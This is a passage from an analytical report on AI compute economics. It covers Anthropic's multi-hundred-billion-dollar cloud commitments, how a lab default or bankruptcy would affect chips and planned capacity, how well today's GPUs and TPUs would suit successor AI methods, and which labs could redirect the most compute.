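| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall; it can cancel only for Amazon's material breach |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Anthropic can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or cancel any part that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

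These three add up to $276.2 billion. The November 10 amendment lists a much larger total of $900.9 billion for purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all related to compute and infrastructure", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Many articles cite $895.4 billion, which is the same measure from the November 2 amendment.

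The total includes agreements that Anthropic signed after the end of September. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts the table of contractual obligations at about $320 billion. Most of the remaining $575 billion is probably leases that hadn't started by the end of September and contracts signed in October. Neither total includes the $150–175 billion that Anthropic also expects to pay under arrangements without a fixed dollar amount.

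Other published totals mix firm obligations with ones Anthropic could cancel. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reported in September, citing a confidential draft, that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That share matches the three cloud minimums at the time plus $161.2 billion of leases for Broadcom equipment, which totaled $413.7 billion. The rest was an agreement with the chipmaker AMD and up to $84.5 billion for chips from xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice.

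By October, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a total of at least $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. That total equals the October filing's minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft plus the SpaceX maximum. If the newer SpaceX agreements have the same notice period as the earlier ones, Anthropic could easily get out of almost a third of it. In a stall, Anthropic would probably give up the SpaceX chips before most of its others.

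OpenAI has announced even larger commitments, but outsiders know less about the terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. These reportedly included $300 billion for computing from Oracle over about five years, or about $60 billion a year. OpenAI would not owe all of the $500 billion planned for its Stargate project, because it expects to share the costs with Oracle, the investment company SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX. OpenAI has confidentially filed for a stock market listing, as Tom's Hardware notes, but hasn't published a prospectus that would separate firm obligations from plans.

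### How long Anthropic could pay during a stall

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services as of June. That is a little over 1% of what Anthropic has agreed to spend.

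Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can still pay if demand disappoints (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Even if those forecasts are well calibrated, growth would have about a one-in-ten chance of falling short of the plan, and a stall might be the cause.

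By a rough calculation, the company can draw on about $252 billion before fees. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. It then sold about $79 billion of shares in its listing and arranged to sell another $26 billion to business partners, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

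Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures that imply non-compute costs of about $5.7 billion, excluding a $2.0 billion non-cash charge. That left about $11.3 billion for compute, or $45 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic's compute commitments total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the first year and an average of about $117 billion a year after that.

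| Revenue after September 2026 | Available for compute each year | When the money would run out |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter level | $45 billion | around the end of 2030 |
| Falls by half at once | $11 billion | around the middle of 2029 |

This assumes that payments are spread evenly after the first year, that other costs stay the same and that Anthropic buys no computing beyond its commitments. It also counts $14.8 billion of bank credit that might not be available in a slump. Still, the company could probably survive several years without growth, which makes a sudden collapse in its payments less likely. But investors would see the problem coming and might refuse to lend or buy shares long before the cash ran out. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's bonds were already rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

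Some of Anthropic's other funding would become more expensive or disappear if its revenue fell. It can pay part of its chip rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash. With yearly compounding, each dollar of rent paid this way would become a debt of $1.54 after five years at 9%, or $1.84 at 13%. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

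Amazon's funding could also make an orderly retreat harder. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches specified levels of computing capacity. If Anthropic slowed its expansion to save money, it might lose some of the funding it was counting on.

### Renegotiation and default

A laboratory that couldn't meet its commitments would probably try to renegotiate before it defaulted, and its suppliers would have good reasons to agree. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon makes up about 19% of the roughly $578 billion in orders that Amazon's cloud business had at the end of September, by Sean's calculation. Amazon also owns about 9% of Anthropic on an economic basis, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). If Amazon forced Anthropic into bankruptcy, it could lose a large customer and a valuable investment,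 and would still have to find someone else to use the chips.

They might agree to spread the same payments over more years or to accept a lower price in return for shares. Either would keep existing chips in use. Amazon could easily afford to wait, but a neocloud usually has its own loan to repay. In the example above, the neocloud could accept a 34% price cut and still pay its lender, though it would have nothing left for itself. A larger cut would force it to renegotiate with the lender too.

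Even a non-cancellable take-or-pay contract may not survive the buyer's bankruptcy, so its value to the supplier depends on the buyer's finances. US law lets a company that is reorganising under court protection reject contracts that both sides still have to carry out. The supplier can claim damages, but it usually has to share what is left with the other unsecured creditors.

If the neocloud defaulted as well, its lender could seize the chips and sell them. The lender would probably get the best price by selling a working cluster in place, with its network, power and cooling. A buyer who had to move the chips would need space for them and might wait months for electricity.

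Chips could be harder to seize when someone else owns the building. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside companies will provide the site and power and handle daily operations, while Anthropic leases the chips. If Anthropic defaulted, the chips' owner would need the landlord's cooperation to keep them running, and Anthropic might owe the landlord money too.

### Whether bankruptcy destroys capacity

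If a company goes bankrupt, its chips could be lost, or new owners could buy them cheaply and keep using them. Which outcome is more likely depends mainly on the rent the chips could still earn. The next table follows the H100 from the loan example. It assumes that a new buyer wants a 15% return over the next four years and that the rent stays constant.

| Rent per hour | Yearly income after running costs | Share of the loan payment covered | What a new buyer would pay |
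|---|---|---|---|
| $1.55 | $10,100 | 100% | $29,000 |
| $1.00 | $5,300 | 52% | $15,000 |
| $0.60 | $1,800 | 17% | $5,000 |
| $0.40 | $0 | 0% | nothing |

At any rent between $0.40 and $1.55, the first owner can't pay its debt from the chip's income, but a new owner who bought the chip cheaply can still run it at a profit. If the rent fell to $1.00 after a year, the lender would be owed about $25,100 and could sell the chip for $15,000, or 60% of the debt. A supplier's guarantee like Broadcom's would add about $3,200, so the lender would still lose money, but the chip would remain available for use.

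Below $0.40, most owners would switch the chip off, though someone who expected a successor method might buy it and store it. Bankruptcy by itself therefore destroys little computing capacity, and a long period of very low rents is a greater threat to it.

Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom helps to produce, are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's chips because they serve a narrower group of users. Most AI software already runs on Nvidia's chips, so thousands of companies could use a seized H100. The obvious customers for a very large cluster of TPUs are Google and a few laboratories. If one of those laboratories had just failed, the lender might have to accept whatever Google offered.

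A bankruptcy can also make the chips less useful without damaging them. If lenders sold a 100,000-chip cluster in a hundred lots, each buyer could still run inference on its share, but nobody could use the whole cluster for one training run. Some of the engineers who kept the cluster working would also leave. Such a sale would hurt a successor method that needed many closely connected chips more than one that could run across many separate sites.

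### Capacity that exists only in contracts

A default could do much more damage to capacity that hasn't been built yet. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion, only about 8% falls due in the year after September 2026, and about half falls due between 2031 and 2045. Much of that money is for the use of data centers and chips that don't exist yet, so it doesn't count as part of today's stock or as a reserve that a successor method could use.

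Suppliers can be late even when demand is strong. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies would arrive later than planned. Anthropic warns of delays in permits, power connections and chip supply. The Microsoft contract lets Anthropic cancel if delivery is late, and it might do so if a stall began before the capacity was ready.

How much of a planned project was built would depend on how far along it was. A company that had only reserved land could stop at little cost. One that had ordered chips might owe a penalty or have to resell them, while one with a nearly finished building would often do better to complete it. Once the nearly finished projects had opened, the stock of computing capacity would level off well below what the contracts had implied.

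This problem extends beyond the laboratories. EconoTimes reports that the European Central Bank estimated large technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. The estimate covers more than AI chips, but it shows how much future spending companies have promised without yet recording it as debt.

### What happened to fiber-optic cable after 2001

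The telecommunications bust that began around 2001 is the best-known case of an overbuilt network outlasting its builders. Companies had laid far more fiber-optic cable than they needed, and by widely quoted estimates they were using less than 5% of the fiber in the United States. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12.4 billion of debt. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised company. The network kept operating, and in 2011 a competitor, Level 3, agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion including debt.

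This supports the claim that bankruptcy mostly moves equipment to owners with lower costs. The original investors lost nearly everything, but the new owners got the cables without the old debt and could profit at much lower prices.

The comparison fails because AI chips age faster than fiber. Fiber can last 25 years or more, and engineers can increase how much data it carries by replacing the lasers and electronics at its ends. It could sit unused for ten years until demand caught up. If AI chips last six years, as many owners assume, nearly all of the present stock would be gone by then. Better software can make an old chip more useful, but it can't add memory or reduce the electricity the chip needs for each operation.

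Another difference between the two booms is that most of the fiber was unused from the start, whereas customers are renting nearly all the powered AI chips they can get. Demand would have to fall a long way before a similar share of chips stood idle. Chips are also easier to reuse in some ways, since a data center can serve customers across a continent, while a cable is useful only along its route.

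The buildings and power connections at an AI site are more like fiber than the chips are, because they can last for decades, although owners may have to rebuild the cooling and power distribution for new chips. They account for about a third of the cost of an AI campus, or $14 billion per gigawatt by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. If a successor method arrived ten years into a stall, its developers would need new chips, but they might save the two or three years it takes to build a very large site.

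## Whether today's chips would suit a different kind of AI

If a successor method appeared within about five years, most of the chips sold by the end of 2025 might still be working. Their usefulness would depend on which calculations the method needs. Companies bought these chips mainly to train and run transformers, and a chip that is very fast at one kind of calculation can be very slow at another.

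### What the chips do well and badly

AI chips get most of their speed from special units that multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations, but the chip only has to move 3*n*² numbers, including the result. At two bytes per number,

operations per byte = 2*n*³ / 6*n*² = *n* / 3.

An H100 needs to do about 295 operations per byte moved to or from memory to keep its matrix units busy. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes about 2,700 operations per byte, so memory doesn't slow it down. Adding two long lists of numbers takes only one operation for every six bytes, which would use about 0.06% of the matrix units' capacity. Fast links let thousands of chips split very large matrix calculations among them.

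By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its matrix units but only 67 trillion 32-bit operations in its general-purpose units. A method that can't use the matrix units may therefore run about 15 times slower. Several kinds of work have further problems:

- **Irregular memory access.** The chip reads at least 32 bytes at a time. If a program needs one two-byte number from each of many random places, 15/16 of what the chip reads is useless.
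- **Branching.** The chip runs its threads in groups of 32 that share each instruction. If half a group has to do something different, the whole group goes through both versions.
- **Scattered zeros.** If 90% of a model's parameters are zero, it seems to need a tenth of the work. But doing that tenth at a fifteenth of the speed takes 1.5 times as long as multiplying everything, zeros included.
- **Strictly sequential work.** If each step needs the result of the one before, more chips don't help.

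A new generation of chips can speed up matrix multiplication more than other work. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) notes that this happened with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and exponentials, which transformers use to calculate how much attention each token gets. If a program spends 90% of its time on matrix multiplication and a new chip makes only that part four times as fast, everything else grows from 10% of the running time to 31%. Nvidia doubled the speed of key exponential instructions in Blackwell Ultra and has announced further increases for the next generation, Rubin. It had a reason to fix this bottleneck because nearly all its customers run transformers. A new method with a different bottleneck would have to attract many users before a chipmaker did the same for it.

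### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the methods needed for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks remained impractical for decades because ordinary processors were bad at multiplying matrices. Most specialized AI computers of the time were built for logic programming, then the leading approach. Neural networks became practical only once researchers ran them on GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

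Machine translation went through a similar change. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google's 2005 translation system learned from over a trillion words on more than a thousand processor cores. Systems of this kind improved as they grew for about ten years. Researchers had experimented with neural translation since at least 2006, but it took off only when GPUs became powerful enough. Within two years it dominated the field's annual competitions, and Google switched to it in 2016.

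In both cases, the hardware people had used to scale up the old method wasn't what made the new one work. This is a reason to doubt the reserve view, since a large stock of chips may suit only the method its owners bought it for. But a mismatch is less likely now, because researchers already use GPUs for nearly all their neural network experiments, including the unusual ones.

A successor that researchers discover on GPUs will probably run well on the installed stock, because otherwise it would have done poorly in its first tests. For the same reason, researchers are less likely to discover a better method that runs badly on GPUs. Suppose half of all good ideas suit GPUs and the rest cost ten times as much to test. If researchers split their money equally between the two kinds, they would test ten ideas of the first kind for each idea of the second, and about 91% of their successes would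 suit GPUs. The hardware lottery therefore makes a large overhang more likely once a successor exists, but it could also lengthen the wait for one.

The strength of this effect is uncertain. Hooker's best recent example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to better handle rotated objects and the relations between their parts. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but extremely slowly on GPUs and TPUs. This made them hard to develop, but it doesn't show that they would have succeeded on other hardware, and Hooker accepts that such questions are difficult to answer. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that transformers attracted more investment and better tools because they ran efficiently on GPUs, which can make their success look inevitable in hindsight.

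Researchers can also adapt an idea to the hardware. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few parts of a large network. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) notes that this leads to irregular memory access, which general-purpose hardware handles poorly. Developers still use these models because they found ways to group the tokens so that each part does a large matrix multiplication.

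A deep slump would weaken the selection further by making chips cheap. If the rent for an H100 fell from $2.74 an hour to its running cost of about $0.40, researchers could test an idea that used the chip about one-seventh as efficiently for what it costs to test a well-suited idea today.

### How specialized the installed chips are

| Hardware | What it can run | Main difficulty for a new method |
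|---|---|---|
| GPUs from Nvidia and AMD | Almost any program | Slow without matrix multiplication |
| Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium | Most neural networks | Less flexible, with fewer experienced programmers |
| Cerebras and Groq | Many models, if they fit | Little memory close to the arithmetic units |
| Etched | Transformers and, according to the company, at least one other design | Almost no independent information |
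| Taalas | One model | Can't run or train any other |

Cerebras and Groq keep a model's parameters on the chip, where the arithmetic units can read them much faster than from separate memory chips. A Cerebras chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has 44 GB of this on-chip memory. It can run or train any model that fits in that memory, according to *Hardwired*. Groq's first chip has only about 0.23 GB, so a model with 30 billion one-byte parameters would need at least 130 such chips. AMD and Cerebras are also building a combined system in which GPUs process the user's prompt and Cerebras chips generate the answer.

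In 2024, Etched announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer design built into its circuits. The company said the chip couldn't run the main older types of neural network, including recurrent ones, or the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2. But Etched (2026) now reports that its systems also run Mamba, which isn't a transformer, so its current hardware may be less specialized than originally planned. eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) reports, however, that the company had released no independent test results.

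Taalas builds a single model's parameters permanently into the chip. The first version contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. Bajic, who runs Taalas, claims in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for each user, almost ten times as many as the best competing hardware. Users can change how much text the model considers and add small sets of extra parameters, but they can't replace the model. Bajic says the company can turn a new model into a chip in two months.

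Almost none of the stock from the 2023–2025 build-out is this specialized. Taalas announced its first product in February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). Etched was still testing its first racks with customers in June. Etched's contracts are worth just over $1 billion, about what the five largest buyers spend on computing equipment in a day.

Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs bring in about 80% of AI chip revenue. GPUs probably make up a smaller share of installed computing speed, because Nvidia's prices include a large profit and Google makes TPUs mainly for its own data centers. TPUs and Trainium account for most of the rest. No one seems to have published a count of the other chip types, but a reasonable guess is that well under 1% of the stock can run only one architecture or one model. Adding everything from Groq and Cerebras probably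 brings the total to no more than 1–2%.

A long pretraining stall could increase that share. Hooker mentions a rule of thumb that new hardware pays off only if people will use it for the same purpose for more than three years. At present, a company that bought chips with one model built in would probably want to replace them within a year or two. If models stopped improving, the company could use the chips to serve customers for much longer. AMD (2026) has agreed to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with GPUs, so chips of this type might become common. A successor method couldn't use them, but they might take over some customer workloads and leave more GPUs free.

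### How the candidates would run

A method can have a large training overhang whether it uses 4% or 40% of each chip's speed, as long as that percentage stays the same in the larger run. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) describes image generators that ran on existing chips "through scale rather than efficiency", with larger clusters making up for the poor fit. Inefficiency is a bigger problem after training, because every copy of the model needs more chips.

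**State-space and other recurrent models.** Instead of looking back at the whole text, a state-space model such as Mamba keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it after each token:

new state = *A* × old state + *B* × new token.

In Mamba, *A* and *B* depend on the token, which lets the model keep some information and drop the rest. Calculating this one token at a time makes little use of the chip's matrix units. In 2024, Tri Dao and Albert Gu rearranged the calculation for Mamba-2 so that the chip could process whole stretches of text with matrix multiplication. They reported that the central part of the model ran two to eight times as fast as before. Older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, are harder to rearrange because they apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step.

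State-space models could use the installed chips better than transformers do for very long texts. Patel and Singh calculate that a 128,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B needs a 42.9 GB cache. A server with eight H100s has about 500 GB left after loading the model, enough for 11 such conversations. If a state-space model of the same size had a 0.5 GB state, the server could hold about a thousand. The state would probably be the bottleneck, because the model can't look up a detail it has dropped.

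**Diffusion language models.** These models start with a block of hidden or random tokens and correct many of them at once, repeating this until the text is finished. GPUs seem to suit them well, although *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that researchers might neglect them for lack of efficient hardware. The H100 in the earlier example takes 17.9 milliseconds to read the parameters of a 30-billion-parameter model. In that time it can also do the arithmetic for 256 tokens, which takes 15.5 milliseconds. If a diffusion model finishes 256 tokens in 32 passes, it takes about 0.6 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for a transformer that generates one token at a time.

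In 2025, the company Inception reported that its small diffusion model for programming generated more than 1,100 tokens per second on H100s. But 32 passes over 256 tokens take 32 times as much arithmetic as one pass. A server that already handles hundreds of short conversations at once has little arithmetic capacity to spare, so the speed advantage could disappear there. Arithmetic is therefore the likely bottleneck, which would make the chips' matrix units more useful than they are in ordinary inference.

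An AI capable of continual learning changes its parameters while people are using it. The calculations are the same as in ordinary training, so GPUs can do them, but each user might end up with a different model. Ten users of the 30-billion-parameter model can share one 60 GB copy of its parameters. If each user has a separate copy, the chip can hold only one copy, and its total output falls from about 420 tokens per second to 54.

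Learning also takes more memory than answering. With the usual training method, each parameter needs about 16 bytes instead of two, so this model would take up 480 GB, or six H100s. Developers could avoid most of the extra memory use by training only a small part of the model. If 1% of the parameters were specific to each user, storing them would take 0.6 GB per user, rising to about 5 GB while the model was learning. Memory would remain the bottleneck if useful learning required changes throughout the model.

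A world model predicts how an environment will change, for example what a camera will see after a robot moves its arm. Most current world models are large neural networks trained on video. They rely on the same matrix multiplications as language models, so existing clusters should be suitable for training them.

Running world models in real time is harder, because each frame depends on the previous one and on what the user has just done. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces 24 frames per second, which leaves 42 milliseconds for each frame. An H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read everything in its memory once. A model that filled that memory could therefore make only one pass per frame, while many video generators make several. Spreading the model over more chips would help until communication between them took too long. AI chips would be much less suited to a method that learned from a conventional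 physics simulator, because such simulators involve many branches and irregular calculations.

**Brain-like and spiking methods.** In a spiking network, each neuron only occasionally sends a brief signal to others. In principle, only the neurons that receive a signal need to compute. This saves energy on neuromorphic chips, which have circuits modeled on neurons, but on a GPU it leads to scattered zeros and irregular memory access.

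In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested a compromise by training SpikingBrain, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. They reached an MFU of 23.4%, somewhat below the 30–50% typical of large training runs. The model's spiking scheme left about 69% of its signals at zero, but it would need different hardware to benefit fully from this. On an H100, processing only the remaining 31% in the general-purpose units would take almost five times as long as processing all the signals in the matrix units.

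If a spiking method worked only on neuromorphic chips, today's stock of chips would give it almost no overhang. Patel and Singh conclude that neuromorphic chips aren't ready for production at the scale of the largest models, so the method's developers would have to wait for factories to make them. According to Hooker, developing a new chip takes two or three years and costs $30–80 million, and hardware made from new materials can take 10–20 years.

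Not every brain-like method uses spikes, however. The algorithm that Byrnes expects to run on one gaming GPU might use ordinary matrix multiplication instead.

### The move to very low precision

Much of the recent increase in chip speed has come from using fewer bits for each number. A GB300 can perform about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second but only 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit ones. An H100 can perform about 1 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. A successor to today's AI that needed 16-bit numbers would therefore get about 2.5 times as much computation from a GB300 as from an H100, rather than the 15 times that 4-bit numbers would allow.

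The common 4-bit format has only 15 values: zero and, with either sign, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To represent other numbers, the chip multiplies each small group by a shared scale. This fails when one number is much larger than the rest. If a group contains a 100 and many 1s, a scale that fits the 100 turns each 1 into 0.06, which the chip rounds to zero. Patel and Singh report that language models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters often have outliers of this size. Engineers have found ways to handle outliers, such as storing them at higher precision, but they developed these techniques for transformers. A different kind of AI might need new techniques or might not work at 4 bits at all.

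Low precision is especially awkward for methods that learn in very small steps. If a 4-bit parameter is 3 and the learning algorithm adds 0.01, the chip rounds the result back to 3. Developers usually avoid this by storing a more precise copy of each parameter, but the copy takes up memory. A finished language model doesn't need the copy, but a continual learner would need it for as long as it was learning.

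The newest chips are also much slower at high-precision arithmetic. An H100 can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, while a GB300 can perform little more than one trillion. Scientists use these operations to simulate weather, materials and other physical systems accurately. Software can recover some of the lost speed by combining many low-precision operations, but mainly for matrix multiplication. A successor to today's AI that depended on precise physical simulation might therefore run better on H100s from 2023 than on the chips that replaced them.

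## Who could redirect the most compute, and how quickly

Google owns more AI chips than any other company. OpenAI owns hardly any, but if a successor method appeared, OpenAI could probably redirect about as many chips to it within a few weeks as Google could. Over that time, the number of chips a company can redirect depends on how many it can decide the use of, whether or not it owns them.

### Owning chips and deciding what they do

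The owner of a leased chip can sell it, borrow against it and choose the next customer, but the current customer decides what it runs until the lease ends. For example, Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Anthropic could switch those chips to different work the same day, whereas Amazon would have to break its agreement with Anthropic to train its own model on them.

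Anthropic has also written software that distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. If a new method ran well only on Nvidia's chips, Anthropic could free some of them by moving some of its customers' work to the other chips.

An AI developer can't redirect all the computing capacity that runs its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, using capacity that made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may be unable to switch this capacity to research. Microsoft's capacity for serving OpenAI's models may have been up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, but Epoch leaves it out of OpenAI's total.

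Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that data-center developers or outside investors own part of some clusters. A lender with a claim on the chips has no say over what the chips run, but it might object if the owner ended the lease whose payments were repaying the loan.

### The five largest laboratories

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of the five largest US developers was using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together.

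| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is one of the more reliable ones. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million chips. The Anthropic figure depends mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing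 that year. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain part of the gap.

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. DeepMind could have had more compute than OpenAI or little more than half as much.

OpenAI could have redirected roughly 870,000 H100e, the half of its compute that went to research, without turning away customers. Anthropic could probably have redirected about 700,000, given its research share of about 60%. If DeepMind also used half its compute for research, it could have redirected about 800,000. These estimates are too close and too uncertain to rank. No laboratory could have used all of its research compute in one synchronized run, because the chips were spread over many sites and, in Anthropic's case, were of several incompatible types.

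All of these stocks have grown since. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It expected their computing power to roughly quadruple again, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e and Anthropic nearly 5 million. No published count confirms this.

SpaceX reported more recently that its capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts on September 30, up from 0.6 a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. If the added power all went to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, SpaceX had between 1.5 and 2 million H100e, depending on whether the 1.7 gigawatts includes cooling. But SpaceX has leased much of this capacity to other companies.

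### What the other chips do

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of Epoch's higher estimate of the world's operating stock and 51% of its lower one. Epoch's conclusion that the five laboratories used less than half of that stock is therefore likely but not certain.

Their share is limited mainly because the companies with the most chips have other uses for them. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or around 4 million operating H100e. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that use Gemini. DeepMind shares the other half with search, advertising and other internal products.

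Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Its recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see, are now large transformers. Outside analysts thought these systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. Meta has since moved more of its chips to frontier AI and rented others from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out much of their AI compute to OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller customers. Chinese companies own another part of the world's AI compute.

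### What an owner could displace

Meta can take chips from its recommender systems without breaking a contract. Suppose it took 500,000 H100e and its advertisements became slightly less effective. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025. Losing 2% of that would cost Meta about $0.90 per chip-hour, which is much cheaper than renting an H100. Losing 5% would cost about $2.30 per chip-hour, close to the rental price. Meta's engineers could estimate the loss by running smaller recommenders for some of its users, so Meta could decide fairly quickly.

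A cloud company has less freedom to redirect its chips. It can stop offering them by the hour almost at once and decline to renew contracts as they end. But customers have reserved most of the capacity, often for years. If the company took the chips back early, it would lose the rent, probably owe damages, and frighten its other customers. Google's agreement with Anthropic runs until 2033, so Google can't count on getting that capacity back for DeepMind before then, even if DeepMind has a promising new method.

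A deal Google made in June 2026 suggests that displacing other work is expensive. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Google has the most AI chips in the world, but it chose to pay this rather than take the same amount of computing from its existing users. It may have needed Nvidia's chips, since most of its own are TPUs.

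Smaller developers are the easiest users to displace, because a richer laboratory can outbid them when their contracts end. Renting a million H100s for 90 days would cost about $5.9 billion at October's average price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, although renting that many would push the price up. Epoch AI considers smaller purchases of computing capacity by OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in rental prices in the first months of 2026.

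### The Colossus leases

An owner that doesn't fully use a large cluster can lease it to another company, as SpaceX did with Anthropic. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would lease all the computing capacity at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that the site had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of power, and that Anthropic expected to have the GPUs within the month. By June the deal also included part of Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs, or $5.30 per GPU-hour.

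SpaceX had several reasons to lease out a site it had built for its own model, Grok. It had moved its training to Colossus 2, and its share prospectus described the lease as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity," as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* adds that a large paying customer was valuable because SpaceX was about to go public. It also suggests that Grok alone couldn't justify the site's cost.

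Bloomberg reported that SpaceX also ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centers (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Colossus 1 has a mixture of H100s, H200s and GB200s, which made it inefficient for training Grok, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so if every chip in a training run gets the same amount of work, the GB200s finish early and wait for the slower chips. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but this makes the run harder to manage. In inference, each group of chips can run its own copy of the model, so the mixture matters much less.

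Anthropic wanted the chips mainly for inference. Its chief executive said the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for eightyfold. It used the new capacity to raise customers' usage limits for Claude.

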